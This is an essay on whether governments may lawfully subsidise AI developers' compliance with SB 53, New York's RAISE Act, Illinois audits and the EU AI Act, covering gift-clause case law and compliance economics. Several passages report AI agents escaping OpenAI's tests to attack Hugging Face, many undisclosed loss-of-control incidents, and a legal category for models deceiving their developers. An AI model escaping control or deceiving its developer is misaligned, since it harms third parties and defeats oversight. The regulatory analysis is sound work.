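# Public subsidies for compliance with AI safety obligations and the public-purpose test

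## AI safety duties, their cost, and the forms public help can take

A compliance subsidy is public money, a tax reduction or a free public service that lowers a firm's cost of meeting a duty it already owes. Governments have paid such subsidies to factories that had to cut pollution and to telephone carriers that had to replace equipment. AI companies are newer candidates for this help. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to publish safety plans, assess the dangers of their models or report serious accidents. Each of these duties is an AI safety obligation, which is a legal duty on an AI developer or deployer meant to prevent or reveal harm.

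Meeting such duties costs money, and some companies will probably ask the public to share the cost. The obstacle is the public-purpose test, which requires that public spending serve the public and not merely enrich a private party. In many American states the test is a constitutional rule. Reports of AI accidents clearly serve the public, but it is much less clear that the public gains by paying a company for a report the law already requires it to file. The answer depends a good deal on exactly what the law requires of companies.

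### The duties in December 2026

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the only one of the three American state laws on frontier AI that is binding so far. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law covers frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

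Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model that includes details such as its release date and intended uses. Developers must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury.

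Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue counting affiliates, have many more duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that sets out how they identify dangerous capabilities, respond to them, use outside testers and guard unreleased models against theft. They must review the framework every year. They must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of their models, every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

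SB 53 does not list the tests a model must undergo. A large developer describes its own approach to testing in a framework and faces a penalty if it departs from it, so the company largely writes its own duty. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this design on the ground that the companies hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies keep the power to check what they disclose. The design is awkward for a subsidy. A state that offered to pay for whatever the framework requires would let the recipient set the size of the bill, and a developer can rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

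The duty to report incidents is narrower than its name suggests. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces, which amount to the model itself), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a high bar. In July 2026, about 700 autonomous AI agents escaped from OpenAI's cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's complaint against OpenAI, as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), alleges that the company acknowledged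 more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Under the loss-of-control category, no such incident would require a report unless it caused death or bodily injury.

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Lawmakers had started from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but does not face that penalty for withholding reports. Developers can also be sued under other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted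 one violation per incident, 80 incidents would come to $400,000, which is not much of a threat to OpenAI. Bonta also seeks orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices or surrender profits, which might hurt it more.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Its amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, closely follows California's law. The main differences are a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The state's Department of Financial Services also gains broad power to write further rules, so the New York duties could grow without a new statute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance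 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this power with the position in California.

Illinois has gone further than any other state on outside scrutiny. Its act, signed in July 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the costly parts start on 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from then a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance, publish a redacted copy of the report and send the report to the state. As in New York, penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

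The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for model developers on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation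 of SB 53.

A separate part of the Act governs high-risk AI systems, which are classified by what they do and not by how much computing went into them. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for these systems through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. These products include machinery, toys and lifts (CADE, *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*). The amendment did not change the Act's general application date (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026), but it expanded the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

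Several bills before the US Congress would regulate frontier developers, but none is law. California may act sooner. Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed a bill on independent verifiers (SB 813) when, in November 2026, he recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) described the proposals, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported on 2 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills drawing on them. Mandatory testing at every stage would cost far more than anything SB 53 now requires, and calls for public help would presumably grow.

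### What compliance costs

Some of these costs are one-time. A large developer has to draft its first framework, build a system for detecting and escalating incidents, and set up the anonymous internal channel through which SB 53 lets employees raise concerns. Other costs recur. The developer has to review the framework every year, write a risk summary every quarter, issue a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model, report incidents when they occur, and, in Illinois, undergo an annual audit.

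Published cost estimates fit these duties poorly. The most detailed ones date from the EU's preparation of its Act in 2021 and concern high-risk systems. In its proposal for the Act, the European Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Renda and colleagues, whose 2021 study supported the Commission's impact assessment, also estimated the cost of a quality management system, the internal procedures that keep a firm compliant. A firm starting from nothing would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The five-year total is €550,000 to €687,000, more than half of which is recurring.

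A frontier developer's costs will be different, because its main expense is testing the model. Computing time for standard tests can be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, less than $2 a trial. But those benchmarks covered tasks like coding and customer service. Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, secure facilities and sometimes trials with human participants, and $40,000 would cover little of that.

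An Illinois-style outside audit should cost less than a fresh round of testing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) defines such a review as one in which an outsider with no stake in the company judges whether it has followed a given set of rules, which may be a statute, a standard or the company's own policy. The reviewer reads records, interviews staff and checks what the company did against what it promised, but need not repeat every experiment. The price will still depend heavily on the depth of the audit, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

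There are no actual invoices to work from, so this example is invented to show the rough scale of the cost. Suppose a large frontier developer spends $2 million on setting up its systems, employs ten people full-time on the duties at $400,000 each, including overheads, and pays an outside auditor $1 million a year. The recurring cost is $5 million a year, and the first year costs $7 million. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 1 per cent of revenue in an ordinary year and 1.4 per cent in the first. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the recurring cost is 0.05 per cent, and it would be 0.1 per cent if these assumptions were doubled.

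The gross figure also overstates the cost the law adds. In passing SB 53, the California Legislature found that the major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice. Their new costs are mostly for preparing documents, meeting deadlines and hiring lawyers, since they were already paying for much of the underlying safety work. They can also reuse some of the documents. SB 53 accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger publication such as a model card, the technical description many developers release with a model. A framework written for California should need little change for New York, which requires a nearly identical list of topics.

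Two states charge the companies instead. New York will divide the running costs of its new AI office among the large frontier developers, and Illinois authorises similar fees. This is roughly the reverse of a compliance subsidy, because the regulated firms pay for the regulator. A legislature that wanted to subsidise the same firms would need to explain why it was both charging and paying them.

### The forms of a subsidy, and what is not one

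Suppose the Illinois audit costs $1 million and the state decides in 2028 to cover $400,000 of it. The state could award a grant before the work begins, which helps a firm short of cash but puts public money at risk if the audit turns out badly or never happens. It could instead reimburse 40 per cent of the invoice afterwards. The state would then see the audit report before paying, but its share would rise to $600,000 if the auditor's price rose to $1.5 million. Or it could offer a tax credit for 40 per cent of the cost, which comes directly off the firm's tax bill. A credit doesn't require an official to choose the recipients, but a loss-making company has no tax bill to reduce, so it gains nothing that year unless the state pays out the credit in cash.

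In the last form, a public laboratory could test the model free of charge and give the developer results that it would otherwise have had to buy. The EU has something close to this in its regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before putting them on the market. CADE reports that the July amendment widened access to them and added one at EU level. A developer that saves $400,000 on an evaluation the law requires is in the same financial position as if it had received a grant of that amount, but free testing is easy to overlook because the firm receives no money.

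Several arrangements resemble a compliance subsidy without being one. The distinction matters because the objection to paying someone to meet a duty applies only if they have that duty.

In procurement, the government buys something for its own use. If a state plans to put a chatbot in its benefits offices and hires a laboratory to test it first, the state receives a service that nobody owed it. But if the same state paid a developer for an incident report that the developer must file by law, the payment would be a subsidy, even if the contract were labeled a purchase.

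An exemption can save a firm more than any grant, but it does so by removing the duty. SB 53 spares frontier developers below $500 million in revenue from writing a framework, and the EU's postponement relieves makers of high-risk systems of their duties until the new dates. Neither requires public spending, but the public goes without the protection while the exemption lasts. Under a subsidy, the public should get the protection and pay part of its cost.

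Public funding for research differs from a compliance subsidy when no law requires the firm or university to do the work. SB 53 provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power and foster research of public benefit, but only if the legislature appropriates money for it. A university team that used CalCompute to invent better safety tests would be doing research, while a large developer that used it free of charge to run the evaluations in its own framework would be receiving a compliance subsidy.

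The state's own administrative work also falls outside the definition. When California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reads incident reports, it is doing its own job, not the developer's. Ordinary tax deductions are a closer call. At the federal rate of 21 per cent, deducting the cost of a $1 million audit saves a profitable company $210,000. But the company can deduct rent and every other business expense in the same way, so the deduction is better seen as part of how governments measure profit than as help with a particular duty.

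Whether a payment counts as a compliance subsidy can depend on when it is made. Levi and colleagues advise developers to consider a trial audit before the Illinois requirement begins. If the state paid for a trial audit in 2027, it would be funding work the developer was not yet required to do, whereas paying for the same work a year later would be a compliance subsidy.

### The argument against paying

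If a firm already owes the work, a simple argument seems to rule out paying for it:

1. Public money may go to a private firm only if the public gets something for it.
2. A firm that owes a duty will perform it, or the state can make it do so, without payment.
3. So paying for performance buys the public nothing it was not already due.
4. The subsidy therefore fails the public-purpose test.

From 2028, the developer must commission the Illinois audit and publish the redacted report whether or not the state contributes. By this argument, a $400,000 state contribution would give the public the same report and leave the developer $400,000 better off.

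The word "something" in step 1 is ambiguous. If it means anything of value, an audit report qualifies and the subsidy passes. The argument works only if "something" means a benefit the public would not otherwise have had. People who disagree about compliance subsidies may well be disagreeing about which meaning the public-purpose test requires, and this is a question of law as much as of economics.

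The first claim in Step 2, that firms will comply without being paid, is a prediction, and a fairly safe one for a developer that wrote a safety framework before any law required it. The second, that the state can make the rest comply, depends on the penalties. If the hypothetical developer with $5 million of yearly costs published no framework and sent none of its four quarterly summaries, and each omission counted as one violation, California could seek at most $5 million, about what the developer had saved. New York could seek $13 million, made up of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four. The EU's ceiling is higher still for any sizeable company. The second claim therefore looks solid in the EU and rather weak in California, at least before counting the lawsuits and damage to reputation that open defiance would bring. It also assumes that the firm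 has the money, since no penalty can make a company buy an audit it cannot afford.

Step 3 follows only if developers would perform a duty in the same way with or without a subsidy. This is nearly true of an incident report with a fixed deadline and four required items of information. But for a framework whose content the developer chooses, or an audit whose depth depends on the auditor's budget, the law sets a minimum and leaves a wide range above it. A state could in principle subsidize only the work above that minimum.

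## The public-purpose test in American constitutional law

Courts differ on whether the public-purpose test requires a benefit that the public would not otherwise have had. Some accept any real benefit to the public, such as cleaner air. Others look for a benefit that the firm promised in exchange for the money and did not already owe.

### Why states adopted gift clauses

The stricter reading grew out of gift clauses, state constitutional provisions that forbid giving public money to private parties. In the half century before 1880, American counties and towns put large sums into private railways and canals, and when the companies failed, taxpayers had to cover the debts. Many states then adopted these clauses. In *Turken v. Gordon*, an Arizona case, Vice Chief Justice Hurwitz (2010) repeated an older description of the period's "orgies of extravagant dissipation of public funds". The delegates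 who wrote Washington's constitution feared powerful corporations above all, according to the Washington Supreme Court in *Housing Finance Comm'n v. O'Brien*.

The clauses differ in wording. Arizona's bars the state and its cities and counties from making "any donation or grant, by subsidy or otherwise" to a person or company. Washington's forbids local governments to lend money to a company, except to support the poor and infirm. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, California forbids its legislature to make gifts of public money, New York bars the state from giving or lending its money to private undertakings, and Illinois requires governments to use public funds only for public purposes.

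Read literally, some of these clauses would forbid spending that almost nobody objects to. In 1913 a California appeals court struck down a $15,000 appropriation to send Civil War veterans to Gettysburg for the battle's fiftieth anniversary. Most courts soften the clauses with the public-purpose doctrine, under which spending that serves the public is not a gift even if a private party profits from it. Nobody has defined "public purpose" well, and Arizona's judges decided long ago that examples explain it better. Their examples include slum clearance, membership in a league of cities and a water line that served a single factory. They also mostly let elected officials decide what counts as a public purpose, and intervene only if the officials have "unquestionably abused" their discretion.

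Judges can defer so much that a gift clause no longer limits subsidies. By the early 1970s Montana's courts had decided that its gift clause required only a public purpose, and the delegates who rewrote the state's constitution then dropped the clause as unnecessary. *Economic Development Incentives Must Be “Necessary”* (Mulligan, 2017) quotes the scholar Richard Briffault, who called state public-purpose requirements "largely rhetorical" and found that virtually every state supreme court had upheld some direct aid to individual firms by the end of the twentieth century. Arizona's courts still enforce their clause, which makes the state stricter than most, so its cases are better evidence of how far a gift clause can reach than of what a typical court would do.

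The federal government faces a looser rule than any of these. The US Constitution allows Congress to tax and spend for the "general welfare" and has no gift clause. Since the 1930s, when it upheld the Social Security Act, the Supreme Court has let Congress decide what the general welfare requires, unless its choice is plainly arbitrary. Paying federal taxes also does not usually entitle someone to sue over how Congress spends them, but local taxpayers brought several of the leading gift clause cases in state courts. A court would almost certainly allow Congress to pay frontier developers to write the incident reports that California already requires, but a state legislature would have to consider whether its own constitution allowed the same payment.

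### Arizona's two-part test

Arizona's modern test comes from *Wistuber*, a 1984 case about a school district that released a teacher from some or all of her classes to serve as president of the teachers' union, while still paying part of her salary. The Arizona Supreme Court found that the arrangement served a public purpose. It then compared what the public paid with what it received, because a payment that far exceeds the value received is a subsidy, whatever its purpose. The court upheld the agreement because the union president had taken on substantial duties for the district and the sum was modest.

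A good purpose isn't enough to justify public spending. Hurwitz gives the example of a city that buys a garbage truck. The purchase serves the public, but if the city pays twenty times what the truck is worth, it has made a gift to the seller. He also imagines a broken sewer line that will spread disease unless someone repairs it, which competent contractors would do for $5,000. If a city could count the lives saved as part of what it bought, it could pay a contractor $5 million and call the price fair. Arizona courts therefore consider the market value of the repair and ignore the value of preventing the epidemic.

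In Turken, Phoenix had agreed to pay a developer up to $97.4 million for the use of 3,180 garage spaces over 45 years, or about $30,600 a space. The challengers conceded that this might have been a fair price for exclusive use, but the public had exclusive use of only 200 spaces, while shoppers at the development could fill the rest. The city replied that the new shops would generate more in taxes than it was paying. The court refused to count the taxes because the developer had not promised to produce any, and because the duty to pay them came from a law that applied to everyone. The judges thought the agreement "quite likely" unconstitutional, but they let it stand because their earlier opinions could have misled the city. They applied the clarified rule only to later deals.

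Peoria, a city near Phoenix, made one of those later deals. It promised Huntington University, a private institution based in Indiana, up to $1,875,000 to open a branch campus, and the university's landlord up to $737,596 towards renovating the building. The city's expert put the economic impact of the campus at $11.3 million over five years, more than four times the roughly $2.6 million the city had promised.

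Writing for a unanimous court in *Schires v. Carlat*, Timmer (2021) accepted that economic development was a public purpose but still held the deal unconstitutional. The university and the landlord had promised to run their own businesses, but they had not promised the city any particular economic result. Timmer compared this to a hamburger chain taking public money in return for opening a restaurant. Every business has some effect on the local economy, so if such effects counted as what the city received in exchange, it could justify subsidizing any business. The university had also agreed to join the city in "economic development activities", but the contract described them so vaguely that the court found no value in that promise either.

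Schires also settled that courts defer to elected officials about whether spending has a public purpose, but not about what the public receives, which they assess at market value. The court thought it irrelevant that the university would not have come to Peoria without the money. These points matter for compliance subsidies because a city can show that its subsidy changed what a firm did and still lose, if the change was not something the firm gave to the city.

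### A duty the recipient already owes

In contract law, consideration is what one party gives in return for the other's promise. A promise to do what the law already requires is usually not consideration, even if it is specific and valuable. For example, a police officer who arrests a thief in the ordinary course of duty cannot normally claim the victim's reward.

Arizona's court brought this idea into the state's gift clause in *Gilmore v. Gallego*. Phoenix let four members of a union local leave their ordinary jobs to work full-time for the union on city pay, and gave the local thousands more paid hours each year. This cost the city about $499,000 a year. In return, the city claimed better labor relations, seats for the released employees on its committees, and the union's help for workers with grievances. Justice Bolick (2024) dismissed the better relations as an indirect benefit and the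 committee work as tiny, especially since the city gave the released employees extra time off for doing it. He also rejected the help with grievances, because the Phoenix City Code gave workers the right to representation by the union, so the union already had to provide it. "Preexisting legal obligations cannot constitute consideration for Gift Clause purposes," he wrote.

In Gilmore, the union owed the obligation to the workers it represented. A frontier developer's duty to report an incident is different, because the state directly imposes the duty and also receives the report. This seems to make the developer's case worse. If a city cannot pay a union for what the union owes to third parties, it is hard to see how a state could pay a company for what the company owes to the state. Bolick also supported the sentence by citing the treatment of taxes in Schires, and businesses owe taxes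 to the government under general law. The Goldwater Institute's *Paulin's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2024) soon drew on the same passage in another subsidy case. The institute's lawyers had argued for the challengers in both Schires and Gilmore, so this is an advocate's reading, but it follows the text closely.

A later court could treat the sentence as a supporting remark, because the Phoenix arrangement would have failed without it, given how little the city received for its half a million dollars. The rule also binds only Arizona. In Turken, the court said that its comparison of values did not address spending outside contracts, such as direct help for the needy, where the recipient promises nothing. A company might argue that a plain grant also falls outside the comparison. That argument looks weak, because a grant to a corporation that promises nothing in return is about as close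 as one can get to what the clause literally forbids.

New Mexico's supreme court had reached a similar result much earlier, on different grounds. A 1913 statute required every county to give at least $500 a year to an incorporated county fair to help pay the prizes for its exhibits. One such fair was a private company with shareholders, and it had offered the prizes itself. The court agreed that fairs were educational and served the public, but held that the payment was an unconstitutional donation because it would discharge an obligation the company would otherwise have had to meet from its own funds. The state could have run its own fair and paid the prizes, since those would have been its own expenses.

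The fair had taken on its obligation voluntarily, which limits the comparison with a regulated firm. In a closer case, Justice Shillinglaw (1958) considered a law that reimbursed utilities for moving their lines to make way for new highways. He reasoned that building the highway was the government's job but moving the gas company's pipes was not, so the reimbursement was also an unconstitutional donation. His opinion repeated the language of the county fair case almost word for word.

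### Public money for pollution equipment

The nearest precedents for AI compliance subsidies come from the early 1970s, when new environmental laws forced factories to install expensive equipment. States and local authorities offered to help by issuing bonds and passing the money to companies, whose payments covered the principal and interest. Investors paid no federal income tax on the interest, so they accepted a lower rate than they would have demanded from the companies. For Weyerhaeuser, a timber company in Washington, the parties assumed a $13 million bond with a 25-year term and an interest rate two percentage points lower. The company would have saved $260,000 a year, or $6.5 million in all, and the federal treasury would have borne much of the cost.

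The North Carolina Supreme Court's *Stanley v. Department of Conservation and Development* (1973) rejected a plan to help finance pollution controls for Albemarle, a pulp and paper company whose mill was breaking state pollution limits. The court did not doubt that cleaning up the river and the air would benefit everyone. But the state was already using its regulatory power to make the company do it, and the company admitted that it could pay and had started building. The court concluded that the public gains nothing when the state helps an industry to finance "facilities the law requires the industry to construct without such aid", especially when the industry can finance them itself. It added that the subsidy would be unfair to competing mills in other counties, which might get no help.

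This constitutional ruling more or less contains step 3 of the argument against paying. The North Carolina Supreme Court also considered the hardest case for the argument, a company that would shut down without help. Saving the jobs would then be the only public benefit, and the court had already ruled in 1968 that the general benefits of attracting industry did not justify direct state aid to it.

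Courts in two other states reached the same result. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Opinion of the Justices* (1971) found that state loans for private waste-treatment plants violated the ban on lending the state's credit. Justice Utter (1974), in *Port of Longview v. Taxpayers*, struck down the Washington bonds for Weyerhaeuser and for Kaiser, an aluminum company. The local authorities had disguised their loans as leases, in which they rented the equipment from the company and immediately rented it back for a term one day shorter. Utter found that this gave them nothing of value to which they were "not already by law entitled". He didn't need to decide whether clean air was a public purpose, because Washington's clause forbids loans to companies even when they serve one.

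Arizona went the other way, under the same clause on which Peoria later lost. Holohan (1973), in *Industrial Develop. Auth. of Cty. of Pinal v. Nelson*, upheld a $30 million bond issue for air pollution equipment at a copper smelter. One stated aim of the statute was to "facilitate compliance" with environmental standards, so this was in effect a compliance subsidy. The court asked only whether the spending had a public purpose, and protecting people's health obviously was one. It did not adopt the comparison of values until Wistuber, eleven years later. Timmer still cited the smelter case in 2021 as a good example of a public purpose, but she didn't discuss what the public had received in exchange. It is not clear that the case would come out the same way today if someone raised that question.

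Most courts sided with Arizona. Utter acknowledged that a majority of the state supreme courts to consider similar plans had approved them, and cited decisions from ten states, including Illinois. His list slightly overstates the support, because it includes a 1955 North Carolina decision even though the same court had struck down its state's pollution bonds the year before Utter wrote.

The majority of decisions, which upheld the bonds, are also less helpful to a state that wants to pay AI companies than their number suggests. In the typical bond plan, the company repaid the money and the local government had no liability if it failed to, which made it easier for judges to say that nobody had made a gift. A company does not repay a cash grant, so these decisions support a compliance grant only in part. The decisions against the bonds apply almost fully, because judges who thought that a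 repayable loan gave away too much would presumably think the same of a grant.

Legislatures kept pursuing the bonds after these defeats. The North Carolina General Assembly later created a state authority to finance pollution control facilities, and in 1981 the Washington State Legislature passed a law on revenue bonds for industrial facilities, including pollution control. North Carolina's courts also became more tolerant of business incentives when the state was competing with others for jobs. Stanley is still a clear statement of the objection to paying for compliance, but anyone relying on it today would have to address fifty years of legal change in the opposite direction.

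### Whether a subsidy has to be necessary

Mulligan offers a reason for the objection that doesn't depend on the wording of any one clause. If the public would have reached its goal without the subsidy, the payment bought nothing and was therefore a gift. The clearest example is a company that asks for money to open a plant in a town after committing to go there, when its promise to come is worthless to the town. EU State aid law has a comparable requirement, the incentive effect.

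Mulligan separates cases by whether governments are competing for a project. When two states bid for the same car factory, a court can usually assume that the subsidy affects the company's choice, although he would require companies to disclose every site they are considering so that officials could check. Without competition, he wants courts to examine the project's finances and ask whether it would go ahead without public money. A developer that must report incidents is clearly in the second situation. It would have trouble claiming that it might take its reports elsewhere, because New York will soon require nearly the same ones.

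Not every court accepts the argument. Mulligan cites a 1998 Maine decision holding that the recipient's economic need does not settle whether aid has a public purpose. He also assumes, as most courts had, that a state can validly buy a company's promise to locate there. Four years later, Schires rejected that assumption for Arizona, so courts there would not uphold a subsidy merely because it was shown to be necessary.

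The two approaches usually agree about mandatory duties but can reach different results where enforcement is weak. Suppose a smaller frontier developer in California, to which SB 53's penalty does not apply, would not report an incident unless the state paid it. Under Mulligan's reasoning, the payment is necessary and buys a real report, but under the rule in Gilmore it buys nothing because the developer is already legally required to report. The Gilmore rule seems right here, even though the state would not get the report. Paying firms because they are hard to punish would give other firms a reason to become harder to punish, and the state could raise the penalty instead.

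### Paying for incident reports, and for extra data

Suppose a state with Arizona's gift clause and California's reporting duty offers a frontier developer $50,000 for each critical incident report. A court would readily find a public purpose, since officials need the reports to warn people and prevent a repeat, and it would not ask whether the program was wise. But the payment would violate the gift clause because the state would get nothing of value for its $50,000. The developer must already file the report within 15 days, so its promise to file doesn't count. The state could not justify the payment by pointing to the disasters that reports might prevent, just as a city can't pay $5 million for a $5,000 sewer repair because of the repair's wider benefits.

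Courts in the states that have passed AI laws might well reach a different answer. California's courts generally do not regard spending for a public purpose as a gift, even when a private party benefits, and Illinois was on Utter's list of states that had approved public financing for industry. A tax credit open to every frontier developer would be even harder to challenge, because it involves no contract and no favored company. Utter noted that Washington already offered tax credits for up to half the cost of pollution-control equipment, and did not suggest that they were unlawful.

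The state could instead buy something the law does not require, such as a monthly log of every loss of control during testing, including those SB 53 leaves out because nobody was hurt. The log would serve the same public purpose as the mandatory reports, and the developer would give up something it was free to keep.

No market exists for records of AI near-misses, so a court judging the price would probably have to start from the cost of producing them. If the log took half the time of an engineer who costs $400,000 a year, and lawyers charged $50,000 to remove confidential material, the developer would spend $250,000 a year. Arizona forbids only gross disproportion, so a payment of $300,000 looks safe, but one of $5 million does not. The contract would also have to specify which events the log covers and how often the developer must deliver it, and make payment conditional on delivery, because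 the Arizona court has twice refused to credit promises too vague to enforce. Snell & Wilmer's *Arizona Supreme Court Holds Agreement Violates Gift Clause* (2024) recommends an independent economic analysis of what each side gives and gets.

The state should not include the mandatory reports in the same contract. In Gilmore, Bolick warned that officials cannot protect a gift by placing it inside a larger, otherwise valid agreement. If a $2 million contract assigned $300,000 to the log and the rest to reports that the developer already owed, a court could consider the $1.7 million separately and strike it down. Grants for a developer's safety staff carry another risk. Bolick also doubted that the Phoenix deal served a public purpose, because the city neither supervised the released employees nor learned how they spent their time. A state that paid the salaries of a company's safety team but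 let the company direct the work would be in much the same position.

SB 53 adds a difficulty absent from the older cases, because it turns a large developer's promises into legal duties. A company whose published framework commits it to sharing near-miss logs with the state must share them or risk a penalty, so it cannot sell them to the state. A competitor whose framework lacks that commitment can sell the same kind of logs for $300,000. The first company could also delete the commitment and then offer its logs for sale. A state that wanted to buy extra data would have to guard against this, perhaps by refusing to pay for anything a developer's framework had promised in the previous two years.

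A subsidized safety measure can also become a legal requirement during the contract. If New York's Department of Financial Services used its rule-making power to require these logs from January 2028, public money would pay for logs the developer was already legally required to keep during the last two years of a three-year contract that began in January 2027. A court might judge the contract by the circumstances at signing, but it might not, so the simplest protection is a term that ends the payments when the legal duty begins.

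## Additionality: whether the money changes what an obliged firm does

In the Peoria case, Arizona's judges thought it irrelevant that the university would not have come without the city's money. Economists, by contrast, ask what a firm would have done without the subsidy and credit the subsidy only with the difference. Step 2 of the argument against paying is about that difference. If firms perform their duties without payment, or the state can make them, the difference is zero and a compliance subsidy is a gift. But some firms do break the law, and money might get them to stop. The case for paying then depends on how many such firms there are and what it costs to reach them.

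### More, sooner or better

Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the subsidy. Deadweight is subsidy paid for what the recipient would have done anyway. Officials cannot observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the subsidy. They have to estimate it, either by comparing recipients with similar firms that got nothing or by finding out what recipients were planning before the subsidy became available.

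In the Illinois example, the audit costs $1 million and the state contributes $400,000. The clearest gain would come from a developer that commissions the audit only because of the subsidy. The whole audit would then be additional, and the state would have paid less than half its price.

Most developers would probably buy the audit anyway, but the subsidy might bring it forward. If a developer has its first audit at the start of 2027 instead of the start of 2028, the public gets scrutiny a year earlier, which matters a good deal if the auditor finds a serious fault. This gain happens only once, so if the state keeps contributing in 2028 and 2029, it is paying for audits that would have happened at the same time without the subsidy.

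The money might also make the audit better, for instance by letting the auditor repeat some of the developer's experiments as well as read its records. This is the hardest gain to check, because the developer can move its own money around. Suppose it had budgeted $1 million for the audit and receives a $400,000 grant. If total spending on the audit rises to $1.4 million, the whole grant was additional. If the total stays at $1 million, the developer has shifted $400,000 of its own money to something else and the additionality is zero, even though it has receipts proving that every dollar of the grant went to the auditor. If the total rises to $1.1 million, a quarter of the grant was additional. Even that could overstate the gain, because the few firms able to audit a frontier developer may charge more when they know the state is contributing.

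### When a firm complies

Economists usually predict whether a firm will obey a rule with a comparison that the economist Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. Let *c* be the cost of complying, *q* the chance that the authorities detect and punish a breach, and *F* the penalty. A firm that breaks the rule expects to lose *qF* on average, so if it cares only about money, it complies when *c* is no more than *qF*. If the state pays *s* to each firm that complies, the firm's own cost falls and the condition becomes:

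*c − s ≤ qF*

The hypothetical developer whose yearly costs are $5 million faces a maximum penalty of about $5 million in California. The state would almost certainly notice a missing framework, because anyone can check the company's website. But a court might not impose the maximum. If the developer expects to pay half of it, the expected penalty *qF* is $2.5 million, and the developer saves money by breaking the law. The state can close the gap by paying $2.5 million a year or by doubling the expected penalty.

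A subsidy and stricter enforcement are therefore substitutes. A grant for half the cost has the same effect as doubling the expected penalty, because *c*/2 ≤ *qF* is the same condition as *c* ≤ 2*qF*, and a grant for nine-tenths of the cost is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by ten. On this model, if California and New York restored the $10 million maximum their lawmakers first proposed, ten times the present one, they would bring as many developers into compliance as by paying 90 per cent of their costs, at almost no cost to taxpayers.

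That result assumes that firms respond only to fines and grants. They also want to keep their customers, employees, insurers and reputation, and these may be worth more to them than the cost of compliance. This is presumably why the major developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. For such a firm the condition holds with no grant and no fine, so neither one changes what the firm does.

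The cost of compliance also includes any losses that compliance causes. An engineer and a lawyer might write an incident report in a few days for $20,000. But if the company expects the news to cost it $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers, then *c* is $3.02 million. With a 20 per cent chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, *qF* is $200,000. The state would have to pay $2.82 million for one report, and covering only the $20,000 would not change the company's decision. If OpenAI kept most of its loss-of-control incidents from the public, as California alleges, the expense of writing reports is unlikely to be the reason.

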